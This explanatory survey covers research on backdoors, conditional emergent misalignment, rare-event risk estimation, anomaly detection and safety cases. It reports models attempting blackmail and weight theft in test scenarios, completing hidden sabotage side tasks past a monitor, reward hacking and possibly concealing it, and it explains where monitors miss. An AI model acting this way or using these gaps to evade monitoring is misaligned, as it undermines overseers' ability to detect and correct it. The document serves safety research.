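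In a two-dimensional example, let refusal be the direction r = (1, 0), let b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a layer outputs (1, 1). Deleting the part along b gives (0.16, −0.12) and so removes most of the refusal signal, which is the first number. Kim and colleagues instead make the change along u, the part of b at right angles to refusal, which here is (0, 0.8). This gives (1, −0.75), which has no component along b and the same refusal signal as before, but the second number changes more than under simple deletion. The more b overlaps with refusal, the shorter u is and the larger the edit must be. If b lay entirely within the refusal directions, no edit could remove the part along b without changing the refusal signal.

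In the real models, Kim and colleagues protected four refusal directions because most of the overlap lay outside the main one. Their method had the lowest average attack success rate among the defences they compared, and it changed replies to ordinary prompts the least. However, it can only protect traits that somebody thought to list, and it needs a known trigger.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

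A correction can leave a trigger in a model even if nobody planted one on purpose. When developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, it may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed remedies. They asked the corrected models the usual test questions, then asked them again with a cue that resembled the bad training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

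| Model and remedy | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code mixed with 10% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing harmless data into the training set stopped the model from giving misaligned answers to the usual questions, but left much of its disposition to give them. Training on harmless examples afterwards worked far better, though it did not fully restore the behavior of the original GPT-4o, which gave no misaligned answers even with the cue.

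The cues that trigger misaligned answers can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues applied this to data that trains a model to take on the persona of Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of replies to such questions. With inoculation, most of the models did so in 1 per cent or fewer, but the rate was close to 100 per cent when the inoculating instruction was given again after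 training. Some models took on the persona even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that shares some words with the inoculating one but has the opposite meaning.

Inoculation works better when a model trains on answers it wrote itself, as it typically would in reinforcement learning. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, about 12 per cent of such a model's answers were misaligned when the instruction was repeated, compared with 22 per cent for a model trained on another model's answers. Dubiński and colleagues still consider these remedies worthwhile because they often reduce misbehaviour both with and without the cue. But a developer can't treat a clean result on standard questions as evidence of how the model will respond to prompts that resemble the bad data, especially if she doesn't know which training examples were bad.

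### Automated search for corrections

Finding a good correction takes many attempts, and AI agents can now make them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early agent built to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) covers ten failures, including deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small open-weight model and sharing their results.

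The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, so going from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This discourages methods that fix only one symptom. When the researchers let agents work on a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

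For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The selected methods kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly all audits run with Petri, a tool that uses another AI system to invent multi-turn scenarios meant to provoke the failure. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the humans could not revise the ideas they submitted and the agents' figure is the best of many noisy results.

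This is better evidence of a changed disposition than a drop on the original benchmarks would be, because the new tests varied the setting. But they all measured a failure that somebody had already described. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The check for side effects was fairly coarse. The agents' methods had to preserve the model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, but each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction following fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each method passed because its loss was within the margin of error.

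In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best correction reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, using only about 2,400 training examples. Here Chen and colleagues treated all ten failures together and rejected any correction that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected corrections that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, because a higher score would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside the test.

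Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways such automation could go wrong, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own models. After assessing a series of cybersecurity incidents, it wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved.

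## Measuring and bounding what remains unexplained

A developer can't write a test for a failure that nobody has described, so she needs other grounds for believing that whatever she hasn't examined is benign. The weakest is a long record without failures, which she can collect without understanding the model, and the strongest would be a proof. Each covers a different set of inputs and leaves different harms possible.

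### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p in each run, and a developer makes n independent runs. The chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If all of 3 million runs are harmless, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about one in a million.

That may not be low enough. If a model will answer N queries and the developer wants to expect fewer than one harmful answer, she needs about 3N test runs with no harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that at that scale, a one-in-a-million behaviour can occur thousands of times a day.

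The runs also have to cover many questions, with several replies to each. Three million replies to the same 300 questions are weak evidence of how the model would answer any other question, and a single reply to each question shows little about what the model might answer next time. To measure the limits of single replies, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreak, and used another model to judge the replies.

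| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes, because even a tiny error rate matters in tests this long. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark about 63 per cent of the requests by mistake, though it can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's replies.

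The bound applies only to the distribution of inputs the developer sampled. If a trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary query in ten billion, 3 million runs will almost certainly not include it. The bound will still be correct, because harm is rare on ordinary queries, but an attacker who knows the phrase can cause the harm every time. An engineer has a similar problem when the hidden quantity never changes during the recordings.

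Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, mention a possible remedy, testing on a distribution wide enough to include every input the model could receive. If the test distribution gives every input at least c times its deployment probability, the rate of harm in deployment is at most 1/c times the rate in the test. But c may be extremely small. In a test that draws tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular ten-token phrase has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. The developer would have to show that harm is rarer than that, which no amount of sampling could do.

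### Making rare events common

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event occurs by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and a deliberately unsafe version gives the same replies once in 10. A researcher who draws 500 replies from the unsafe version will get about 50 harmful ones. She weights each by 0.001, the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. Her estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

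Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a steering vector to the model's activations. To keep it from diverging too far from the original model, they let it write only the beginning of a reply, or mix its predictions with the original's. Their estimates of the probability of a harmful reply matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

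The method works well for dangers that researchers already know how to provoke, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how it can fail when the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original model's harmful replies. In the example above, suppose half of the harmful replies are of a second kind, which the unsafe version gives only once in 10 million attempts. In 500 replies the researcher will almost certainly see only the first kind, and her estimate will be half the true rate. If the second kind turns up once, its multiplier is 500, and the estimated probability jumps above 100 per cent.

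*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples from the original model and uses more computation on partial replies that look likely to lead to the rare event, so it doesn't need a separate unsafe version of the model. A researcher still has to specify the event.

### Estimates without an example

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wanted a method that could estimate the probability of a rare model output without finding any input that causes it. They tested several methods on transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a particular token would score highest as the next token when the input tokens were drawn independently at random, for example from Spanish text or Python code. They chose tokens that scored highest on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, according to a reference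 sample of 4.3 billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that favoured the token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recorded the final activations for random inputs and split each into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. It then treated the parts as independent and paired every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recordings yield 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

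Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the output in question. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that code's probability.

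Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests and added a method that approaches the event in stages. If an activation has to pass nine thresholds, and one in ten of those that reach each threshold pass it, the probability of the whole event is one in a billion. The method estimates each of the one-in-ten probabilities separately. It explores possible activations rather than texts, so it may reach activations that no actual text would produce.

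In these tests, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. The staged method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depends on how much worse underestimates are than overestimates. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. A tenfold underestimate scores 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4. By this measure, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than the staged method, which had won or tied when errors in both directions counted about equally.

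A developer who wants to show that something is benign should prefer to overestimate its risk. But a method that usually overestimates risk doesn't provide an upper bound, since it can still underestimate the risk of the one event that matters. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. Nobody has yet tested these methods, which extrapolate from activations, on large models or on harms that unfold over many tokens.

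### Estimates from the weights

ARC has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour directly from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example of why this might work. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about 3 million in total.

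As with combining two imperfect detectors, the whole gain depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be a trillion times higher, so the researcher needs a reason, based on the network's structure, to believe they are independent.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs will behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rough argument from its structure gives an average output of 0. The network is then tested on 100 inputs and outputs 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because there is no known structural reason to expect the same result on the other inputs. By this standard, 3 million harmless runs don't establish that runs on other inputs would be harmless.

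People need not be able to understand the structural reasons. ARC imagines an explanation in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network itself, that an algorithm uses to calculate the estimate. This explanation would be nearly as complete as full interpretability, but no person would have to understand the network.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running inputs through it. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying a fixed function to each number, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm carries an approximate description of the distribution of activations from one layer to the next. For example, if the input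 to a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The algorithm can also track the correlations between units and how their distribution departs from a normal one.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes using less than a hundredth as much as sampling did. They did especially well on rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an algorithm using about as much computation as N samples sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30 per cent.

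These networks are untrained, however. Training introduces structure that the algorithm doesn't track, and ARC expects the algorithm to need extra information about where to look. The theoretical guarantee is also an average over random weights, and trained weights aren't drawn at random. ARC describes the result as part of the base case of a proof by induction, with the harder step from untrained to trained networks still to be done.

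### Why a small remainder may still matter

Researchers can measure how much of a model's activations a sparse autoencoder leaves out. If ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations h, the remainder is r = h − ĥ. Some researchers call this remainder dark matter, as in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

One common measure is the share of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of r divided by the average squared distance of h from its mean. Another is the drop in performance when researchers replace h with ĥ and run the rest of the network as usual.

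Both measures are averages over a sample of text, so a low figure doesn't rule out complete failure on a rare kind of text. An activation pattern that occurs once in a million texts barely affects either measure. An autoencoder could therefore reproduce most of the variance while missing most of the concepts, as Amodei's estimate suggests may have happened with Claude 3 Sonnet.

A part of the activations with little variance can also have a large effect on what the network does. Suppose one activation is usually about 10 or −10 and another about 0.1 or −0.1. An autoencoder that drops the second loses only 0.01 per cent of the variance. But if the network refuses a request whenever the second activation is positive, the reconstruction is missing the information that determines whether it refuses.

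The performance measure would detect this if the sample included enough requests that the model ought to refuse. Even then, the size of the loss is hard to interpret. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) offers one solution in a different context. It converts a loss into a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that a normal model needed to reach the same loss. If loss is proportional to the amount of training raised to the power −0.05, a model whose loss is 5 per cent higher than normal has a compute ratio of 0.38, which is equivalent to losing more than 60 per cent of the training.

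Removing the remainder can help researchers locate the cause of a behaviour they have already seen. If the model still misbehaves when they replace h with ĥ, the features are enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers can look for its cause among them. If the misbehaviour stops, the remainder may have contributed to it, or the replacement may simply have disturbed the network. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can add a random vector with the same norm as r to the original activations. If that also stops the misbehaviour, disturbance is a likely explanation.

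None of this applies to a behaviour that didn't occur in the test, such as one that needs a trigger phrase. To show that the remainder is benign, a developer would need a limit R on its length for every relevant input, and a limit K on how much a change of length 1 can increase some measure of harm. Neither limit can be calculated from the average error, but together they would show that the remainder can add at most K·R to that measure.

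### Flagging unfamiliar causes

Researchers can use mechanistic anomaly detection without specifying the danger in advance. They record a model's internal activity on inputs they trust, then flag any new input on which that activity looks substantially different. The method is meant to catch cases where the model gives an acceptable-looking answer for an unfamiliar reason.

A simple version measures how far the new activations are from the trusted ones, accounting for which activations usually vary together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, but are always nearly equal, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If they are 1 and −1 on a new input, neither value is unusual by itself, but their difference is 2, which is 20 times its standard deviation on trusted inputs.

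In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many kinds of internal measurement and scoring rules on models with deliberate quirks. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

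Part of the difficulty may come from aiming to detect unfamiliar activations, which are an unreliable sign of harm. A new subject or an unusual language will also produce unfamiliar activations, and most of these cases are harmless. In the sandbagging contest, a harmless habit of overusing double negatives led a team to suspect the wrong model. A harmful process that was already active on the trusted inputs, however, will look normal.

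A quiet detector establishes that the unexamined part is benign only if the trusted inputs involved no harm, the same internal causes never lead to harm on new inputs, and the detector notices every relevant difference in causes. The third condition is especially hard to make precise, because any two different inputs produce some difference in the activations, and somebody has to decide which differences count as a new cause. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

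### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof could cover every input in a specified set, including those nobody has tried. The simplest proof runs the model on all of them. If a model has to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a computer can check them all without anyone understanding the model. This is impossible for a language model because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text.

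*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used explanations of small models to shorten proofs of how well those models perform. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, then calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy over the chosen distribution. A wrong or incomplete explanation doesn't make the bound false, but it may make it too low to be useful.

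An explanation could reduce the work needed to verify a model. Suppose a model finds the largest number by giving it the most attention and then copying it. In outline, a verifier could check that the larger number gets more attention in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. The verifier would also have to show that nothing else the model computes can overturn the result. If it succeeded, a few thousand checks and some bounds would replace 16.8 million runs.

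Gross and colleagues tested the approach on one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Proofs that used more understanding of the model needed less computation. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds, so the bound can serve as a measure of how good an explanation is. They couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about how attention to a number affects the output.

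#### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of "structureless errors" as the main obstacle. These are small terms in the model's computation for which nobody has found a pattern. The verifier can't determine in which direction each term will shift the output, so it has to assume the worst case for every one.

Suppose there are 10,000 such terms, none larger than 0.01 in size, and the right answer leads the next best by 5 points. If the terms had random signs, their sum would usually be about 1 or less, too small to change the answer. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 100, so the proof fails even if the model never makes a mistake. If each of 30 layers could also double an error, the bound would grow about a billionfold.

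Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a heuristic guarantee about the typical case. This would make the bound much more useful for an ordinary program, but it assumes that the errors don't add up in the same direction. In a trained network they may, because training keeps whatever arrangement of weights lowers the loss. The same ARC researcher therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are individually benign and can't combine to do harm. Single neurons are individually benign, since no neuron can deceive anyone by itself, but they can combine to do harm.

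Even with a good bound on accuracy, a model could have a hidden trigger among the inputs it may get wrong. To establish the third premise, the proof would have to bound harm instead of error, which would require a definition of harm precise enough for a program to check. Deception doesn't yet have a definition that precise, though simpler concepts do, such as the largest of several numbers.

### Confining a capability in advance

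Developers may find it easier to limit what the unexamined part of a network can do if they plan for this before training. In a weight-sparse transformer, most of the weights are exactly zero, so most parts of the network have no direct effect on one another. Anyone can check that a weight is zero, and unlike a small average error, this holds for every input. But one part can still influence another indirectly, so developers have to trace every remaining path between them.

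Modular pretraining confines a capability to a part of the network that developers can later remove. In Roland and colleagues' method, each MLP layer of a transformer has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject, such as virology. When the network trains on virology papers, only the core and the virology module are active. The module learns from every batch of these papers, but the core learns from only some of them. After training, the developer can delete the virology module for ordinary users and keep it for approved researchers.

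In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared these with separate models trained without the restricted subjects, an approach that cost five times as much. Deleting a module gave about the same results as leaving its subject out of training, even after the researchers retrained the models on roughly half a million tokens of the restricted material. A method that tries to remove knowledge after normal training did much worse, because retraining recovered most of what it had removed.

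The method had a particular advantage over filtering when labels were missing. When only half of the training data had labels, models trained on filtered data still learned the restricted subjects from the unlabelled half, with a compute ratio of 0.85. The ratio was 0.60 for models with deleted modules. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, it also picks up most of what the network learns from similar unlabelled text. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

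Results stayed close to those from filtering the data in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed the restricted subjects more completely in larger models. Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They also haven't tested the effect of further training such a model as an assistant, which might weaken the separation.

A compute ratio of 0.60 is still far from zero. Much of the ability to predict a virology paper comes from general knowledge of English and science, so the ratio doesn't show whether a model could help somebody carry out a dangerous procedure. Roland and colleagues say that there may be no way to separate a dangerous ability from ordinary knowledge when the ability depends heavily on that knowledge.

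When the separation works, it supports the third premise. If a specified harm requires knowledge of virology and the remaining network lacks it, the developer doesn't need to know what else that network computes. But someone has to name the subject and label at least some of the relevant text before training. There is no similar collection of texts for a tendency to deceive, which might develop in the core while the model learns something else.

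*EMO* (2026) avoids labels by letting the divisions emerge in training. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. Experts are normally chosen separately for each token, but here all the tokens in a document have to use the same limited pool. The aim is for groups of experts to specialise in particular kinds of text and to work without the others. A developer removing a dangerous ability this way would first have to identify which groups contained it.

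### What a defender can guarantee

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies when a defender can be sure of protecting a model against a planted backdoor. This depends on the class of functions the model might belong to and how much computation the defender can do. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which gives the defender some help.

If computation is unlimited, defending a class is exactly as hard as learning it, which means working out an unknown function in the class from examples. Similarly, the engineer who wanted to establish detectability from data had to learn nearly everything about the hidden part's dynamics. When computation is limited, as it always is in practice, defence is strictly easier than learning. A defender may therefore be able to protect some kinds of model that it can't learn from examples, which is encouraging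 for anyone who hopes that partial understanding will be enough.

But if a class of functions is rich enough for an attacker to disguise how a function in it works (obfuscation), no efficient defence can cover the whole class. A developer whose model belongs to such a class can't get a general guarantee by inspecting the model more cleverly.

The theorem doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable, or that ordinary training hides anything as well as a deliberate attacker could. A developer who trained the model herself has information that the theorem's defender lacks, and she can choose a more restricted design, for which a guarantee may still be possible.

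Most cryptographers believe that someone could disguise a program so well that no efficient observer of the finished code would learn anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If training could do the same to a network, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it and to use that record in its estimates. An ARC researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

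## What developers' reports on deployed models rely on

Developers release models without proof that the unexamined parts are benign, so they have to argue for safety on other grounds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In 2024 Anthropic published a sketch of a safety case that would depend on a model's internals. A year later it published a full argument about a real model, but that argument made almost no use of the model's internals.

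### A safety case built on features

The sketch appears in Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). (ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and the company had not yet defined it.) The sketch concerns an imaginary future model that may be able to cause a catastrophe. The model may also be able to tamper with research, behave well only during tests or undermine its overseers. The developers can't argue that such a model is too weak to do harm, so they argue that it couldn't carry out a harmful plan without their noticing the plan in its activations.

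The developers first train sparse autoencoders on every layer and list the human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model, which has shown no dangerous ability in the sabotage tests, labels all the features, and the developers pick out those that match the list. They also prompt or steer the main model into misbehaving and see which features become active.

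Researchers then sort these features by hand. A feature of moderate concern, such as one for deception, may often be active in harmless text, so the developers only log its activation or point it out to the user. If a feature of high concern activates, such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan, the session ends. If features of concern activate more than a handful of times in use, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

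The developers also have to show coverage, meaning that any dangerous reasoning that occurs often enough to cause harm will activate a monitored feature. The author proposes two kinds of evidence for this. For the first, the developers take three models with planted misbehaviour and check that the features are active whenever these models misbehave and that switching the features off prevents the misbehaviour.

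The other is a counting argument about features the autoencoder may have missed. Suppose experiments show that planting a backdoor takes at least 1,000 training examples, and that an autoencoder learns a feature after about 100 instances. A tenth of the model's data would contain about 100 of the 1,000 backdoor examples, which should be just enough for an autoencoder trained on it to learn the feature. The author expects deliberate backdoors to need fewer examples than dangers that arise naturally, so an autoencoder that could learn features for backdoors should also learn features for natural dangers.

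With this argument, the author tries to establish the third premise, which most of the work described so far assumes. If it holds, nobody has to work out what the missing features do, because any dangerous feature would have been too common in the data to be missing. But the author admits that missing features seem hard to deal with, especially if somebody has tampered with the training data, and that the autoencoder might need an unreasonable number of samples or features.

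The count also covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A model may acquire a harmful tendency later, through reinforcement learning. It may also generalise from narrow examples to unrelated subjects, as in emergent misalignment. It is unclear how to count the pretraining examples behind either tendency.

The author lists several other difficulties. A feature for harmful plans will probably be active when the model writes about Voldemort. Whether a feature is dangerous may depend on which other features it interacts with. Features may also change meaning during a long piece of reasoning. The final check is a contest in which a red team tries to build a misaligned model that escapes detection, but it isn't clear what would count as success. If the developers lose one round, improve their methods and win the rest, they may only have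 learned to catch that red team's models.

All the evidence in the sketch is imaginary, and the author says that none of the three sketches fully succeeds. A variation on the sketch could replace the autoencoder features with supervised probes. A team at Google has since added probes to production Gemini deployments, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Running a probe on a deployed model is therefore practical, but Anthropic's next safety argument relied on neither kind of detector.

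### What Anthropic argued about Claude Opus 4

The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, October 2025) mainly concerns Claude Opus 4. It defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for the arguments that company policy will require for more capable models.

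The team originally planned to make three independent arguments, as its lead author explains in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025): that the model was too weak to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of doing so, and that safeguards would stop it if it tried. None of these was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things". The team was fairly sure the models had no lasting malign intentions, but it couldn't rule out that an unusual situation would occasionally make one misbehave. No leading developer had all the monitoring infrastructure the third argument needs.

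The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe and argued separately that each was unlikely. The pathways include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and copying the model's own weights to an outside computer. Most of these arguments rely on three general claims, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

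| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, and similar limits in earlier models | Agrees |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Three tests of sabotage skills, and experience with earlier models | Mostly agrees |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations | An audit of its behaviour, monitoring in use, and two exercises with planted misbehaviour | Mostly agrees |

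All of this evidence concerns capability or behaviour, counting the reasoning the model writes out before it answers as behaviour. Anthropic says it did not use tools that examine a model's internals "in any significant way". It says it would have wanted more internal evidence if Opus 4 had been less similar to earlier models. To deceive the testers about its abilities, Opus 4 would have had to change suddenly from being unreliable to only pretending to be.

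One test of sabotage skills gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task, while another model watched for anything suspicious. Opus 4 succeeded in 26 per cent of cases, even with a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't read. When the monitor could read its written reasoning, Opus 4 consistently mentioned the side task. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in these tests.

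#### Inferring the unseen from the seen

Anthropic also had to address misbehaviour that its audit might have missed. The audit had found that Opus 4 would sometimes attempt blackmail or try to steal its own weights in extreme, artificial situations, but these attempts were obvious to anyone who read the transcripts. Anthropic reasoned that if the model were also making many subtle attempts, some would be only moderately subtle, and reviewers would have caught a few of those. The reviewers found none in dozens of hours of reading.

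This inference is reasonable if the subtlety of a model's attempts varies gradually. It would fail for a model that misbehaved openly when it thought a situation was fictional and carefully when it thought the situation was real, because there might then be no moderately subtle attempts to find. Anthropic relies on the second claim to rule this out, since such a model would have to be careful across hundreds of simulated environments without ever revealing its reasoning.

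Monitoring during use gave some further protection. A supervising model checked 10 per cent of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's coding tool produced for over 90 per cent of the company's employees. In an early test, a monitor of this kind caught half of a set of artificial examples of subtle attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent.

If the monitor checked 10 per cent of harmful actions and raised an alarm on half of those it checked, it would catch 5 per cent of them. After 45 independent attempts, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 90 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because each check also covered earlier steps in the session, or lower, because the threshold in use flagged only around 10 actions in 50,000. The estimate fits Anthropic's conclusion that it would probably notice a large number of suspicious actions but was less sure of noticing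 a single one.

The third premise thus rests on the model's weakness. Anthropic shows that Opus 4 probably couldn't turn a dangerous tendency into a catastrophe without somebody noticing, but not that the unexamined parts of the model contain no such tendency. This is a legitimate way to show that something is benign, as it is for an unstable mode over a short run, but developers have to make the argument again whenever the model becomes more capable.

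Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to deliberately subvert many of its tests and safeguards. It extended its report's conclusion to Claude Opus 4.1, which was only moderately more capable than the model assessed, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also come out before it finished the report. Both were better at recognising tests, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable in other ways.

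### Relying on the model's written reasoning

METR agreed that the risk was low, but it had significant doubts about the second claim. The claim covers complex tasks, but having a misaligned goal or recognising a test may be simple. Opus 4 might do these things instinctively, as METR puts it, without writing anything about them. If so, the model's poor performance at long, secret projects would be weak evidence that its written reasoning reveals its goals.

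Training can also make this reasoning less informative, because penalising a model for writing about harmful plans may remove the writing but not the plans. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the content of Opus 4's reasoning during training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and has moved away from such training in newer models.

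Anthropic and METR disagreed about evidence on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of its training tasks. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the hacks it caught, which might have taught the model to conceal them. Anthropic cited as evidence against this that mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate as hacks in its code. It expected the mentions to decline faster if the model were learning concealment. METR was not convinced, because it isn't obvious how the two rates should compare in a model that is learning to hide its hacking.

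METR also thought that the two exercises with planted misbehaviour provided little reassurance. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that the same auditors would find something rarer or more sophisticated.

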